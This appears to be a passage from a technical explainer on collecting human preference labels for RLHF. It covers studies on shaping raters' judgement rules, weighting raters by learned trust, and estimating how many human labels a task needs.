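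Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this with a game in which a van loses 1 point per move, gains 1 for a coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Suppose the van starts ten moves away. In clip A, it drives three moves towards the destination and scores −3. In clip B, it drives three moves the other way, picks up a coin and scores −2. B scores 1 point more, so the Bradley-Terry model based on the sum of rewards predicts that 73% of raters would choose it. But the van can finish with 40 points after A and only 35 after B, so the regret rule predicts that more than 99% would choose A.

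Untrained people in the study followed the regret rule more closely than the sum rule. Most simulated raters add up rewards, so in a game like this they would disagree with people even about clear clips. A reward model that assumes sums would fit the human choices by undervaluing coins or by adding a reward for being on the road to the destination. More labels would reduce the model's uncertainty without correcting this error.

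The researchers taught all participants the point values, so everyone knew the true reward, then tried to change how people turned those values into choices. They showed one group each clip's sum or regret and taught a second group to calculate it. For a third group, they changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for the sum rule or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for the regret rule.

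To test the labels, they divided each group's labels into training sets, fitted a reward to each set using the target rule, and worked out the best policy for that reward. They then counted how often the policy came close to the best possible score. Each result below is relative to a group that received no such help:

| Intervention | People per group | Target rule | Choices moved towards the rule? | Learned rewards |
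|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Showing the sum or regret | 39 to 43 | Sum | Yes | Better |
| | | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching people to calculate it | 10 | Sum | Yes | Worse |
| | | Regret | Yes | Better |
| Teaching it in one game, testing in another | 10 | Sum | Yes | Better |
| | | Regret | No | Better |
| Changing only the question | 9 | Sum | Slightly | Better |
| | | Regret | Not significantly | Better |

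Showing people the answer isn't practical, because it requires already knowing the true reward that the labels are supposed to reveal. Teaching and rewording don't have this problem, and they can improve the learned reward without extra labels.

In one case, the learned rewards got worse even though people followed the sum rule more closely. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to features of the reward that can't be determined by comparing sums. For example, adding 2 points to every move doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it would reward the van for driving around for ever. It is therefore not enough for people to follow the assumed rule if that rule can't identify the reward.

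Fatigue may explain why teaching people regret in one game didn't change their choices in another. Regret is harder to calculate than a sum, and the people who had learned it reported more trouble concentrating. Wording also had an unexpected effect in a version of the game with tunnels that moved the van to a random place, where one question designed to encourage a third rule significantly moved choices towards regret instead.

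The groups were small and the game was simple, so the results are better evidence that presentation matters than of how much it matters. The rules also differ little when a language model's whole response counts as a single action. They could differ more again when people judge parts of a long working session.

### Raters of unequal reliability

Several people often share the labelling, and some are more reliable than others. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, give each rater $k$ a trust value $\alpha_k$ and predict that rater's choices with

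$$P_k(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_k (R_A - R_B)}}.$$

The software learns the trust values and the reward together. A rater who agrees with the reward learned so far gets a positive value, and one who answers at random gets a value near zero. A rater who is consistently wrong, perhaps after misreading the instructions, gets a negative value, which reverses that person's labels. The software requires a record of who gave each label, but no two raters have to judge the same pair.

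Identifying unreliable raters reduces the number of labels needed. If a quarter of all answers are random and spread evenly among the raters, close pairs need 1.78 times as many labels as they would with no random answers. If the random answers all come from one rater in four and the software ignores those raters, the factor is only $1/(1-0.25)$, or 1.33.

Hosseini and colleagues added trust values to PEBBLE and tested the new method with simulated raters. When one of four raters was always wrong, agents trained with ordinary PEBBLE almost never swept an object into a hole, while agents trained with the new method succeeded about 85% of the time. When that rater answered at random instead, agents learned the task with every method, and the gap between the methods was smaller.

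They also tested five raters on a walking task with 500 to 5,000 labels. When at least four raters were reliable, scores had mostly levelled off by 2,000 to 3,000 labels. With two reliable raters and three random ones, the score was 263 after 500 labels, and reaching a high score took 3,000 to 5,000 labels. Replacing one of the random raters with a consistently wrong one raised the 500-label score to 533, because reversed answers still contain information.

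The method depends on reliable raters outnumbering the consistently wrong ones. In tests without a policy, it found the right reward about 99% of the time when this condition held. When three of four raters were wrong, it learned the opposite of the true reward every time. It also can't distinguish a mistaken rater from someone with different values. Hosseini and colleagues warn that reversing a dissenter's labels could override a legitimate minority preference.

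### Adjusting a simulated label count

The most reliable label counts come from experiments where people gave the labels on a similar task. If you only have a simulated count, the 2017 results suggest planning for about 1.7 times as many human labels and allowing for twice as many. That correction applies to short clips that briefed raters can judge in a few seconds. Harder judgements may need a larger correction.

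A small pilot can give a better estimate. If two raters judge the same pairs and agree on a fraction $a$ of them, and all their disagreements come from random answers, the correction for close pairs is

$$\frac{1}{2a - 1}.$$

If raters agree 90% of the time, the correction factor is 1.25. The researchers who compared summaries in 2020 agreed 73% of the time, which gives a factor of about 2.2. If the simulated rater already made mistakes, the correction should be smaller, because the original count includes some of the extra labels those mistakes require.

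Very small sets of labels are the least reliable. If 10% of answers are random, the chance that at least one of ten labels is wrong is 40%, and at 25% it is 74%. VOTP usually worked with ten human labels, but its losses on the walking tasks suggest that it is worth collecting a few dozen if they are cheap.

A percentage saving measured with simulated raters should hold for real people if human error affects the two methods being compared equally. This is plausible when the saving comes from reusing old experience, but doubtful when it comes from active querying. Given Zhou and Biyik's result, a developer using a crowd should budget for as many labels as random questions would require.
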